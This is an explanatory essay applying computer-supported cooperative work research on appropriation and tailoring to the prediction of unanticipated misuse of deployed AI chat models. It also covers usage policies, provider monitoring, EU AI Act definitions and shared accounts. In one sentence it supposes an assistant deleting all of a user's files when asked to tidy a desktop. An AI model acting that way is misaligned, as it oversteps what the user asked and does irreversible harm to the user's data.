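# User appropriation of deployed AI models and the prediction of unanticipated misuse

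## What appropriation and tailorability mean

Appropriation is the process by which people adopt a technology and adapt it to their own purposes, including ones its designers did not intend. The term is standard in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the academic study of how people use technology together. CSCW researchers developed the idea largely in the 1990s by watching people use email filters, shared calendars and planning software at work. Appropriation now happens on a far larger scale with the AI language models that companies offer to the public. People use these models in ways the companies never planned, and some of those uses do harm. Whether the older research can help a company predict the harmful uses is an open question.

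### Why CSCW came to study use after delivery

The field of computer-supported cooperative work got its name in 1984, when Irene Greif of MIT and Paul Cashman of Digital Equipment Corporation brought together twenty people from different disciplines who shared an interest in how people work. Within ten years, thousands of researchers and developers had taken up the subject, as Grudin recounts in *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work* (1994).

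Researchers gave much of their attention to software that an organization had already installed. *Component-based tailorability* (Wulf, Pipek and Won, 2008) traces this interest to the late 1980s, when personal computers spread through organizations and networks began to connect them. Earlier work on flexible software had focused on individual users, but software now had to suit groups, which differ from one another, take in new members and change what they do. By the time a group's needs change, the designers have usually moved on, so users adapt the software themselves. *CHANGING ROOMS*, an article about the software designer Austin Henderson's research, uses paper as an example of something people adapt in this way. They fold, tear, staple and file it as they like, but run into problems when several of them have to agree on one filing system. In 1991 Henderson and Morten Kyng developed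 the concept of tailorability to describe how people redesign software while using it.

### A practice and a property

The fullest definition of appropriation comes from the computer scientist Paul Dourish. For Dourish, in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* (2003), the word covers everything people do to take up a technology and work it into their daily practice. He chose it to avoid confusion with "customization", which designers of computer interfaces used more narrowly, for explicit reconfiguration: changing the settings or the code to suit local needs. Appropriation includes that. It also includes the case where people leave a system exactly as they found it and simply use it for something else. (Adaptive Structuration Theory, another account of how groups take up technology, has its own sense of "appropriation", and Dourish says that his is different.)

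People can appropriate a system without changing any of its settings. *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies* (Dourish, 1999) gives the example of Portholes, which sent regular video snapshots of offices between Xerox laboratories in Cambridge, England, and Palo Alto, California, so that colleagues could see who was around. One December morning, the Cambridge staff came in to find that their Californian colleagues had used the system to send them Christmas cards, by setting up displays in front of the cameras.

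Tailoring is narrower than appropriation. *Tailorable Groupware* (Mørch, Stiemerling and Wulf, 1998) defines it as modifying an application within the context of its use, to meet needs that the original design did not account for, and distinguishes it from both ordinary use and development. Wulf and colleagues call tailorability a "characteristic of software", meaning the flexibility that a running program offers its users in a form they can manage.

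Appropriation is something people do, while tailorability is a feature of a system, and either can occur without the other. Encyclopedia summaries of CSCW tend to treat the two terms as one, as in "appropriation (or tailorability)", probably because both concern the gap between a general design and a particular situation, the same few projects supplied the early examples of both, and tailoring is one way people appropriate. The Christmas cards were appropriation without tailoring. It is also common for people not to change a system that they could tailor. At the workshop on which Mørch and colleagues reported, Tim Mansfield described a data-visualization system whose tailoring functions seemed useful, yet many users would not use the advanced ones. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) reviews later evidence that tailoring is rare in everyday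 practice and happens mostly around first setup, breakdowns and changes in the user's surroundings. A follow-up study two decades after the early research found the same barriers.

Treating appropriation and tailorability as synonyms invites two mistakes: looking for new uses only where users have changed something, and reading a list of what users *can* change as a forecast of what they will do. The CSCW paper was not about AI companies, but the distinction applies to them. A company that inspected only altered settings would miss everyone who typed an unexpected request into a chat window without changing any settings.

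Tailorability also no longer depends entirely on the software's developer. *Interface Quilt* (2026) notes that customization and tailoring in earlier research traditionally used mechanisms that a developer deliberately provided, such as a preferences dialog or a scripting language. The paper introduces a system that sits on top of existing programs and uses AI to give people the experience of a modified program, even where the developer provided no way to modify it.

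### Buttons and the tailoring culture

The best-known early experiment with tailorable software is Buttons, which Allan MacLean and colleagues built at EuroPARC, the Xerox laboratory in Cambridge, and described in 1990. A button was an object on the screen that ran a piece of program code when pressed. People could keep buttons on the desktop, put them into documents or email them to one another. At first a button contained only code in the programming language Lisp, which most people could not alter. Later versions let users change how a button looked. More usefully, they also exposed its "parameters", the few values someone might want to vary, so that people who could not program could still adjust what the button did. Dourish reports that heavy users ended up with as many as fifty buttons on their screens.

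Later researchers kept returning to the finding that making buttons easy to change and pass around was not enough. The group also needed what MacLean and his colleagues called a "tailoring culture", a shared understanding that changing things was acceptable. In Dourish's retelling, this had an organizational side (tailoring was allowed), a technical side (the system would not break) and a social side (nobody would take offence if a colleague altered their work). The social side took deliberate work, because people had to learn that a button they received by email was now theirs to modify and no longer belonged to its maker. The researchers also urged users to share their buttons and look for ways to improve them. Wendy Mackay, who studied how customizations spread inside organizations at about the same time, also found that customization was collaborative.

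The Buttons study cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of encouragement, because the team that wrote the software also set out to build the culture around it, working closely with a group of users. It does show that people who can change a system may hold back until they believe they are allowed to.

MacLean and his colleagues described another obstacle, the "customization gulf". Setting a parameter took little skill, but anything beyond that normally took programming and a deep knowledge of the system. Language models have since narrowed this gulf a good deal. Sreedhar and colleagues gave eight people an email assistant whose behaviour they could change by describing what they wanted in ordinary words, and followed them for three days. The participants added their own features, mostly by adapting examples they had seen. They also had new problems, such as features that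 did not behave as intended or that filtered mail by mistake, and they learned to monitor what they had made. The study was too small and too short to show whether such habits last.

### Unanticipated use

The Buttons system was designed for users to modify. Robinson (1993), in *Design for unanticipated use*, collected cases in which designers intended a specific use but users found a different one.

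Information Lens sorted email by rules, and one of its advertised functions was to remove junk before anyone saw it. Mackay found in a field study that several people refused to use it that way because they wanted at least to glance at everything. They read their mail first and then ran the rules to file it. The Coordinator, a messaging product built on a theory of conversation, asked users to choose a category for each message. Many ignored the choices and just pressed enter.

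In Robinson's third case, a manufacturer of specialized optical equipment planned production with a system that recorded every part of each product, down to the washers, along with the product's route through the workshops and the hours of labour it needed. The system used this data to calculate a master schedule. Soon after installing it, the company switched from long runs of a few products to customized goods made to order, and the master schedule no longer governed production. The workers kept the system because they had found that running it "backwards" gave them an overview of the whole factory and let them check, for instance, whether the parts they would soon need were on the schedule.

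In each case the users kept the functions but did not follow the order the designers expected. Robinson's explanation draws on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued that people use a plan as a general direction rather than executing it like a computer program. What they do next depends on who is there, what has gone wrong and what is available. Robinson writes that procedures are "more like advice than algorithms". If that is right, more careful research before release would not let designers foresee every use, because people work out part of the use only once they are in the situation.

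Robinson's model of a better tool is the keyrack behind a hotel reception desk. Its hooks are fixed, so no one can hang a key between two of them, but it otherwise leaves people a lot of freedom. Guests see who is in, staff leave bills and messages for one another, and late in the evening the receptionist can see at a glance how full the hotel is. In his account, what people do with a keyrack results from its physical properties, local rules and conventions, and whatever is going on at the moment. Robinson chose his cases to support an argument about design, and most of them come from other people's fieldwork. Although they are good evidence that unanticipated use happens in ordinary workplaces, they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

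In *Designing for Appropriation*, Dix (2007) asks how designers can plan for uses they cannot foresee. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, for example, and email themselves web links instead of using bookmarks. Dix regards such improvisation as a sign that users understand a technology well enough to make it their own, rather than as an oversight by the designer. He argues that nobody can design *for* the unexpected, but "you can design to allow the unexpected". Some designs do not allow it. An espresso machine does one thing very well, but it is hard to think of anything else to do with it. If designs differ in how much room they leave for unexpected uses, then a designer can decide how much room to leave, and users can find the uses themselves.

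Like Dourish before him, Dix offered guidelines for designing systems that leave room for appropriation, but he conceded that such principles are hard to validate. The general claim that design can leave this room suggests that a forecaster can examine a system and judge how open it is to new uses, but it gives little reason to think the forecaster can predict those uses from the same examination.

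### Deployed language models

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model writes. Further training gets it to answer questions and follow instructions. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model writes a reply. Many models can also search the web, run code or operate other software for the user.

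A model is deployed once people can use it outside the research and testing that produced it. The company that offers it is the provider, such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Most people use a model through the provider's own app, while other companies connect their products to it through a programming interface. In both cases the model normally runs on computers that the provider controls or rents, so the provider can see at least some of the requests. Some providers instead publish the model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it without the provider seeing their requests.

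In his 1999 paper, Dourish distinguished two ways a technology can be flexible. It can give people controls to adjust, or it can be open, as email is to any style or subject of conversation. He was writing about office software, but both kinds of flexibility apply to a chat model, which has some controls and a text box that accepts any request a person can put into words. By Dix's standard, this makes it one of the products most open to appropriation, unlike an espresso machine.

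Because users can enter anything in the box, providers publish usage policies, which are rules on what people may and may not do with their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, describe such rules as one way to set clear expectations, alongside other safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* aims to balance beneficial uses against potential harms. Its universal standards include a ban on illegal activity, but Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers.

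Providers often revise their usage policies. Anthropic attributed its 2025 changes to user feedback, product changes, new regulation and its own enforcement priorities (*Usage policy update*, 2025). In an earlier version, *Usage Policy* (2024), it promised to update the rules "as we learn about unanticipated risks from our users".

Providers monitor how people use their models to find out whether they follow the rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists automated tools, human review and user reports. The simpler tools include blocklists, which hold forbidden items such as particular words or web addresses, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "fraud" or "not fraud", usually after training on examples, and reasoning models, language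 models that work through a problem in steps before they answer. A list catches only what somebody has already put on it, while a classifier can recognize a new instance of a familiar category. But someone has to think of the category first, and a use that no one at the company has imagined may not belong to any.

A theory of unanticipated use looks attractive for predicting misuse, but misuse is also what least resembles the cases behind the theory. Nearly everyone in the CSCW studies was trying to get a job done among colleagues, and their improvisations at worst annoyed a designer. Dix did describe some less friendly examples. Before mobile phones were common, people avoided the charge on a payphone by letting it ring twice and hanging up, a prearranged signal to someone at home that they were ready for a lift. A salesman might enter a "phantom order" and withdraw it later, so that a loyal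 customer would find the goods in stock. Dix remarked that whether such subversion counts as an advantage depends on who you are. But the payphone trick cost a telephone company only small change, and the salesman may well have been serving his employer's interests. Both are far less serious than using a chatbot to commit fraud. Whether the theory applies to harmful use depends on whether people who mean to cheat or hurt others adapt their tools, and learn from one another, as those office workers did.

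## Deciding which uses count as unintended

A forecast of unintended use needs a baseline record of what the provider meant people to do. The baseline was easy to find for the planning software in Robinson's factory, because its makers had built it to calculate a master schedule. The workers used it for something else. Chat models have no comparable baseline. Providers publish documents about how their models should behave and how people may use them, but these do not amount to a list of intended uses.

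### The spirit of a technology

Organization researchers faced a version of this problem with office software. In *Capturing the Complexity in Advanced Technology Use*, DeSanctis and Poole (1994) built on the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens and introduced adaptive structuration theory to explain why the same program can have very different results in different groups. They focused mainly on group decision support systems, which let people in a meeting propose and rank ideas. In their theory a technology has a "spirit", roughly how its designers expect people to use it and for what ends. They call appropriation faithful when it keeps to the spirit and "ironic" when it goes against it.

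*Adaptive Structuration Theory*, a university summary from AURA Lab, gives the example of a department whose new software collects everyone's views anonymously so that the group can weigh ideas on their merits. One team uses the anonymity to raise honest concerns and reaches a balanced decision. Another uses the ranking tool to quickly approve whatever the manager already wanted. The second team's use is unfaithful because of its purpose, which might not be visible in a log of button presses.

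The separate concept of appropriation in Dourish needs a baseline too, since it also covers uses beyond the original design.

Later researchers took up the word "appropriation" much more readily than "spirit". In *A Foundation for the Study of IT Effects*, Markus and Silver (2008) suggest that this may be because some scholars criticised the idea of spirit as contradicting Giddens. Markus and Silver still considered something like spirit indispensable, and they replaced it and the related idea of "structural features" with technical objects, functional affordances and symbolic expressions. Loosely, these are the thing itself, what it lets a particular group of users do, and what it communicates to them. The distinction suits a chat model quite well, because the text box allows almost any request while the word "assistant" suggests a narrower role.

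*Advancing the Theory of Adaptive Structuration* also presents a scale that measures faithfulness by asking users how far they *believe* they have used a technology faithfully. This may work among cooperative colleagues, but it would not help a provider much, because someone running a fraud has a reason to lie and most other users have probably never read the documents they would have to be faithful to.

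### Where a provider writes down its intentions

The closest thing ChatGPT has to a written statement of its spirit is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls the assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers" and wants people to be able to customize it to their needs as far as is safe and feasible. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. At the top are "root" rules, which nobody can override and which mostly forbid contributing to serious harm. Next come instructions from OpenAI, then from developers who build on the model, then from users. At the bottom are guidelines that a user can override without mentioning them. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

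The Spec therefore leaves most purposes to the user. OpenAI's later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a person who wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI also explains that a public specification helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". This distinction applies to the model's behaviour, and a model can misbehave while its user does exactly what the provider intended, as when someone asks for a tidier desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. Among the risks that OpenAI lists in the Spec, only "harmful instructions" are about what the user is trying to do.

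OpenAI's current usage policy prohibits real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning, among many other uses, but it does not list what the product is for. In 2021 its rules, then called "use case guidelines", named uses that the company would almost always approve, and an entry from that February clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Developers also had to register their applications and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022 and the registration requirement in November, relying instead on monitoring for violations. An outsider who wants to know which uses OpenAI intends now has only a broad statement of purpose and a list of prohibitions.

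The model's response also does not settle whether a use is allowed. Anthropic warns that triggering one of its automatic blocks does not necessarily mean a user has broken the policy. Models probably make the opposite error more often, answering requests that serve a prohibited use, because, as OpenAI points out, the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. A request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether the person is curious or plans to hand it in as coursework.

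### What European law counts as intended

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a system's "intended purpose" in *Article 3*, point 12 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), as the use its provider has in mind, including the setting and conditions of use. A court can establish that purpose from what the provider says in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. A company that advertises a chatbot as a tutor therefore cannot later claim that tutoring was an unintended use.

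Point 13 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. "Misuse" here means any departure from the intended purpose, even a harmless one. For monitoring, the misuse that matters is use that breaks the provider's usage policy or hurts someone.

Both definitions are current law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, changed the definition of a "safety component" but did not change these two. Most of the duties that depend on them have not taken effect. The rules for high-risk systems will require providers to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, these rules start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August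 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

The Act's ban on systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, already distinguishes between intended and unintended uses. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2026, as the date the ban took effect. A provider can break it by offering a system intended for the purpose, such as a "nudification" app, or by offering a system for other purposes whose design makes such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report. When judging the safeguards, the European Union also considers foreseeable attempts to get around them.

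Nudification apps show a limit of the idea of spirit. If someone uses one to undress a classmate in a photograph, DeSanctis and Poole would call this a faithful appropriation, because faithfulness measures whether a use agrees with the designer's intent, even if that intent was terrible.

### Intended, anticipated and permitted

Discussions of surprising AI use tend to conflate three questions: whether the use serves a purpose the provider designed for (*intended*), whether the provider had listed it before it appeared (*anticipated*), and whether the rules in force at the time allow it (*permitted*).

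Most combinations of answers are possible. A ban, for example, shows only that somebody had thought of the use by the time the company wrote the rule, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that the use surprised the provider. Anthropic now forbids planting disguised material in the sources that AI systems use to answer questions, as well as "sustained and needless" cruelty toward its models. Rules this specific suggest that the company had either come across such behaviour or imagined it, but it is unclear from the policy which. Anticipation also differs from legal foreseeability, which concerns what a reasonable provider *could* have expected, so a company can fail to anticipate something that a court would call foreseeable.

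Permission can also depend on the safeguards in place and on who the user is. Anthropic lets customers use Claude to screen job applicants if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the applicant is told that AI was involved. OpenAI can grant a partner an exception for a use it otherwise prohibits.

A provider may also foresee a use but expect it to be rare. In its 2022 account of misuse, OpenAI acknowledged surprises of this kind. Suppose a safety team lists ten types of fraud, expects one of them to appear in one conversation in a million, and assigns nobody to look for it. If it actually appears in one in a thousand, the team foresaw the fraud but underestimated its frequency by a factor of a thousand. It makes sense to count such a use as unanticipated, because the provider is as unprepared as if it had never thought of it. However, applying this test fairly requires knowing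 what frequency the provider expected, and the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic contain no such figures.

The table sorts six uses by these tests. Two of its entries draw on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which describes GPT-5-Codex as a model for programming work. It also records that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section to the Spec on cases where a person sees the assistant as a companion. The section discourages behaviour that could add to someone's isolation or emotional reliance.

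| Use | Intended? | Anticipated? | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software with GPT-5-Codex | Yes, OpenAI built it for this | Yes | Yes, within the usage policy |
| Screening job applicants with Claude | Within general business use, but not a purpose of its own | Listed by November 2026, expected frequency unknown | On conditions |
| Treating ChatGPT as a companion | Doubtful, since OpenAI discourages emotional reliance | Listed by October 2025, earlier expectations unknown | Yes, but the Spec limits how the model should respond |
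| Building a tweet generator on OpenAI's models | Not in 2021 | Listed by February 2021 | Not in 2021; the 2026 policy has no rule against it by name |
| Sharing a personal ChatGPT account | No | Listed by January 2026 at the latest, expected frequency unknown | No, under the terms of use |
| Making intimate images of a real person without consent, with a general-purpose model | No | Listed in current usage policies | No, and European law also forbids it |

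The anticipation column is the least reliable. A published rule gives the latest date by which a provider had thought of a use, and the real date may be years earlier. For instance, the November 2026 date for applicant screening is only when Anthropic's current policy took effect, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. Internal risk assessments would show the real date for many of these uses, but outsiders seldom see them.

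### Shared accounts

Account sharing is a useful case for all three tests because researchers have studied it explicitly as appropriation. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a subscription to an AI service, usually ChatGPT, and interviewed 36 people about how the arrangement worked. They presented the study at CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference.

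They found four types of sharing, depending on whether the account's owner also used it and whether the group split the cost:

- In "owned-casual" sharing, an owner who uses the account lets friends or relatives in for nothing. One interviewee simply typed the password into a husband's phone.
- In "ownerless-casual" sharing, the account holder does not use it. Typically an employer pays for one subscription and a whole team logs in, in some cases as many as thirty people.
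- In "owned-split" sharing, the owner and the others divide the bill. One student-board advertisement led to a share that cost about $4 a month.
- In "ownerless-split" sharing, a commercial platform puts strangers together, usually three to six of them, and sends each one the login details. One interviewee preferred this to sharing with close friends, who made the interviewee self-conscious.

The groups also had to work out how to share a product built for one person. Some people used ChatGPT's project feature, which they called "folders", to keep their conversations apart from everyone else's. The most common rule was about privacy, but it was weak, since 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted to looking at other people's chats. One married couple disagreed about whether there was a rule at all. One spouse thought it was fine to look, while the other insisted on privacy "even between spouses".

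An office that shares one login is using OpenAI's models for a purpose the company intended, but in a way it did not intend. Song and colleagues point out that the services are organized around individual profiles so that a model can adapt to one person. OpenAI wants teams to use its models, but it sells them a separate plan.

OpenAI certainly anticipated account sharing to some degree, because its *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to share their login details or let anyone else use their account. How many people OpenAI expected to do so is unknown, but anyone who had seen people share streaming passwords could have guessed that some users would share their accounts.

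Since the terms forbid it, sharing is not permitted. Yet Song and colleagues describe it as "not just a breaking of rules, but a form of appropriation". There is no contradiction here: "rule-breaking" describes the practice's standing with the provider, and "appropriation" describes what the users are doing. It is also a mild sort of offence. The ban is in the contract, next to the rules on registration, and the usage policy's long list of harmful purposes does not mention families who share a password. (A business that sells others direct access to the models is another matter, and OpenAI now requires it to get approval first.)

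The study cannot show how common sharing is. Song and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts, social media and online university communities, and they call the sample "exploratory rather than representative". They also removed the nine of 267 respondents who did not share. That low number does not show that nearly everyone in Korea shares an account, because a survey about sharing that spreads between acquaintances will mostly reach sharers. For the same reason, the proportions within the sample, where 45 percent mentioned sharing with family and 8 percent with strangers, may not hold elsewhere. The study does establish that all four types exist, and it provides a good deal of information about how people manage them.

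Sharing on this scale makes it hard to measure misuse by counting accounts, although the researchers were not writing about monitoring. People who shared accounts reported an average of 2.9 users per account, and about a fifth did not know how many people were in their group. If one of three users breaks the rules, a provider that suspends the account also punishes the other two. An account that switches between a child's homework, a nurse's questions and a programmer's code might look suspicious but belong to an ordinary household.

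### Whether a general-purpose tool can have unintended uses

If OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a tool for whatever its users need, perhaps it has no unintended uses, only forbidden ones. This view has some merit. Nobody at OpenAI planned for a user to ask for a name for a goat, but if that request counts as unintended, so does most of what people type. Dix distinguishes between designing *for* a use and designing to *allow* it, and OpenAI deliberately allowed requests like this one. When such requests are harmless, there may be no good answer to whether the provider intended them, and the question matters little.

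A provider's intentions cover not only the subject of a conversation but also who is using the model, at what scale, and what happens to the answers. People who share an account may ask the same questions as people who pay for their own. Training a rival model is a more serious case. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to train a substitute for them, even if someone obtained the answers through normal use and only later put them to that purpose. Every conversation in such a collection could be innocent when it took place, so some unintended uses of a general-purpose tool are invisible in any single exchange.

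For a forecaster, this makes "intended" the least useful of the three tests when the use is a typed prompt. Permission is easier to look up, and anticipation is what a forecast is supposed to improve. Whether a use is permitted or anticipated depends on the date. OpenAI writes that people use its systems "in new ways every day" and that it updates its rules in response, so a use that surprised the company in March may well be in the policy by autumn. Anyone who then checks the forecast against the newer policy will wrongly conclude that the company had anticipated the use. The forecaster therefore has to choose the documents, and note their dates, before making the prediction.

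## Listing what users can change in a deployed model

After choosing the documents that record a provider's intentions, a forecaster lists the tailoring options, meaning every part of a deployed model or its service that users can alter. These range from the wording of a prompt to the model's weights. CSCW researchers made similar lists for word processors and shared workspaces, usually sorted by depth.

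### Levels of tailoring

In the 1990s most tailorable programs allowed surface tailoring, such as changing the colour of a window, and not much else. Bentley and Dourish (1995), in *Medium versus mechanism*, wanted users to be able to change the policies that programmers had embedded "in the heart of the systems we build", which they called deep customization. Helge Kahler's thesis on how people tailor software together, *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring*, includes a good example of such a policy. SHARE, a conferencing tool from 1991, let a group decide before each session how the next speaker would get the floor. The group could let anyone interrupt, require the current speaker to stop first, or have a chairperson choose.

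Anders Mørch classified tailoring by what the user has to do. In *customization*, the user picks from options the designer has supplied. In *integration*, the user attaches another component, directly or through a macro, script or agent. In *extension*, the user adds new code. Henderson and Kyng had drawn much the same distinctions in 1991: choosing between anticipated behaviours, constructing new ones from existing pieces, and altering the system itself.

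These scales measure different things. SHARE was deep by Bentley and Dourish's standard because it changed a policy, but Mørch counts picking a policy from a menu as only customization. In most older software, though, deeper changes took more skill. The Buttons team identified nine tailoring techniques and arranged them as steps up a "slope of tailorability", each meant to be only slightly harder to learn than the one before.

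Users can make deep changes to a language model's behavior with little skill. For example, a student might save the instruction "Question me like a strict examiner and never give me the solution". This changes the assistant's policy, which is about as deep a change as Bentley and Dourish had in mind, but writing the instruction takes no more skill than writing a text message. A list of what users can change in a language model therefore needs to record depth and skill separately.

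### The options in 2026

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the text it receives and the software around it. For each of these, a forecaster can list what people outside the company could change, what resources each change would take, and how much of it the company could see. It also helps to note how many people a change affects and for how long, known in the tailoring literature as its "scope of validity".

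A prompt normally affects one conversation, but users can also save instructions that the service adds to every later one. Memory also carries over into later conversations, but the service writes some of the notes itself, based on what the user has said. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s distinguished *adaptable* systems, which users change, from *adaptive* ones, which change themselves. They also divided each change into initiative, proposal, decision and execution to describe mixtures of the two. A user who saves an instruction takes the initiative and makes the decision. With memory, the software may do both, and the user may find out only later that the assistant has changed.

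To make a custom assistant, a person writes standing instructions, perhaps adds some reference files, and gives the result a name. Role-play characters are made the same way, with a description of a personality and often some sample dialogue. Other people can then talk to the assistant without knowing what its maker wrote.

Connected tools let a model read and act on things outside the chat, such as a mailbox or a calendar. An agent is a model that uses such tools to work through many steps with little supervision. Skill files are written procedures, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent opens when a task needs them. Connecting tools and adding skill files are both integration in Mørch's sense.

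Developers who build on a provider's API control nearly everything except the model itself: the standing instructions, the user interface, and the order of the steps. Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights by training it on new examples. It fits Mørch's scheme poorly because the user adds no code, and Henderson and Kyng's "altering" describes it better.

| Option | What users can alter | Skill | Money | Trace left with the provider |
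|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The request, its tone, examples and attached files, for one conversation | Ordinary writing | None on a free plan | The full text, linked to an account if the user has signed in |
| Saved instructions and memory | Preferences and facts that carry over into one person's later conversations | Ordinary writing | None, or a monthly subscription | The saved text and the conversations it affects |
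| Custom assistants and role-play characters | Personality, standing instructions and reference files, for everyone who opens the assistant | Writing, plus patience in testing | None, or a monthly subscription | The whole setup if the provider hosts it; otherwise only the requests that the host sends on |
| Connected tools and skill files | What the model can read and do outside the chat | A few clicks to connect a tool; plain writing or light scripting for a skill file | Usually a subscription, and more for heavy use | Text that passes through the model, but not what happens later in the connected service |
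| Applications built on the API | Standing instructions, interface, order of steps, choice of users | Programming, much of which a coding agent can now do | Payment by volume, from a few cents for a trial to large monthly bills | The requests and the paying customer, but little about the people using the application; some customers arrange for the provider not to store the text |
| Fine-tuning of downloadable weights | The model's own tendencies, in every conversation with that copy | Preparing examples and running training software, again with a coding agent's help | Perhaps tens of dollars in rented hardware for a small model, thousands or more for the largest | None after the download |

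The sums are order-of-magnitude estimates. Providers change their plans often, so a forecaster should date the table, as with the usage policy. The last column lists what a provider *could* look at, which is usually far more than its staff read.

Users can also switch to a different model instead of tailoring the one they have. Wulf and colleagues cite evidence that people think of replacing software rather than reprogramming it. Someone who dislikes a limit in one chatbot may well switch too, and the first provider then sees only that a customer has stopped sending messages.

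### Placeless Documents and the designer's view

A table lists the options one at a time, but users combine them. Dourish encountered the difficulty this causes in Placeless Documents, a system he and his colleagues built at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto. Users gave a document any number of properties instead of putting it in a folder. They could record that it was a draft, that it was from Keith and that it was due on August 12. Some properties were "active", meaning that they carried program code, which could, for example, log each time anyone read the document. People used the system daily for about two years, and for part of that time a group of around ten relied on it for their email.

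Dourish took three design principles from this work. A system should support multiple perspectives on the same information, it should make the consequences of an action visible, and the application, rather than the infrastructure underneath, should control how people share information.

The need for multiple perspectives came up at an engineering organization that was designing a bridge, where the official filing scheme did not quite suit anyone's project. One engineer filed a document under "Drainage", where it did not belong, because the alternative was so vague that the engineer expected never to find the document again. Dourish's team built a prototype for the organization called Macadam, which treated each set of changes as a translucent sheet laid over the official scheme. The project, the work group and the individual each had a sheet, and the system could remove any sheet to show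 the scheme without those changes.

Chat models also have layers, since the provider, the developer and the user all contribute instructions, and memory may add more. But a user normally cannot remove the developer's instructions to see how the model would have answered without them. Dourish was writing about documents, and the comparison with chat models is an inference, but it suggests that a model produces many perspectives without giving people a way to compare them.

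His principle about consequences came from a problem with the active properties. Once anyone could attach code to a document, an ordinary command such as "open" might trigger something the user didn't know about. His principle about sharing came from building applications for real groups. The designers had planned for sharing by making some properties visible to everybody and others personal, but they found that sharing depended on the task and on how each group chose to work. The Koreans who shared ChatGPT accounts had a similar problem.

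Dourish concluded more generally that when users and tinkerers can freely combine active components, "the privileged position of the 'designer' dissolves". No one, including the system's designers, can determine what the whole system will do.

An office worker might connect a mailbox and a shared drive to an agent, add a colleague's skill file for chasing unpaid invoices, and leave memory on. The maker of each piece understands that piece, but none of them can tell what the agent will do when a customer disputes an invoice. Twenty optional tools, each on or off, allow more than a million combinations, and no company can test them all. Dourish's conclusion probably holds more strongly for agents, because a patient programmer could have read the code in his components but cannot read a model's weights that way. However, his conclusion rests on a design team's experience with its own prototypes,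 and he did not measure how often users were surprised.

The list is still useful because it sets limits. An agent that has no way to send email will not send any, no matter how its user combines the other parts.

### Dix's guidelines

Dix offered seven guidelines for designs that allow appropriation. He meant them to encourage reflection and warned against treating them as "a tick list". He was writing about desktop software and websites, so applying the guidelines to language models is an inference.

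His guideline *allow interpretation* is to include elements with no fixed meaning. On a Mac, a user can colour a file red, and only the user knows whether red stands for "urgent" or "problem". A text box meets this guideline easily. But unlike the Mac, which does nothing with the meaning of red, a model acts on its interpretation of the user's text, which may be wrong.

*Support not control* means giving people the functions they need without making them follow a set procedure. A bookshop administrator asked Dix's team for a flag to mark incomplete orders. They gave her a choice of general-purpose icons and a notes field instead, and the shop later used these to track which books to reorder. Chat models fit this principle well because people can ask for things in any order, while agents fit it less well because they choose many of the steps themselves.

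Models also satisfy *plugability and configuration*, meaning that users can connect the parts themselves. Dix's example was Yahoo! Pipes, a website for combining news feeds and search results, and connected tools now let users combine a much wider range of services. *Encourage sharing* is easy to satisfy because a setup is mostly text that people can copy, and there are also sites where they publish their setups.

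*Learn from appropriation* tells designers to watch for new uses and redesign the product around them. OnCue, a desktop tool from the dot-com years, offered to look up whatever text a user had just copied. One enthusiastic user told the designers that when he wanted to look up something that was not in a document, he opened an empty one, typed the words and copied them. The designers had not foreseen this, and they added a text box to the next release. A provider that hosts its model can learn from its traffic in the same way, and can also spot harmful new uses.

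Language models only partly follow Dix's principle *expose intentions*. Dix's example is a work group that logs in once in the morning and shares the session all day because logging in is slow. If the login exists for security, this may be fine so long as somebody always stays with the machine. If it exists to adapt the computer to each person, the shortcut defeats the purpose. People who know why a rule exists can work around it without defeating its purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* explains many of its rules, but a user who is refused in the middle of a task may get little explanation. Dix limited the benefit to cooperative users, which matters here because a fraudster who learns why a rule exists has no more reason to obey it.

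Models most clearly fail the remaining principle, *provide visibility*. Dix wanted users to be able to see how a system works, so that they could predict the effects of their actions and get the system to do what they wanted. For example, the signal bars on a mobile phone help people find a spot with better reception. Nothing comparable shows users which words in a prompt affected the answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different days. Publishing the weights does not solve this. Wulf and colleagues call software components black boxes when users cannot see the code and white boxes when they can see all of it. Downloadable weights are white boxes by that definition, but a person can look at every number and still not know what the model will write.

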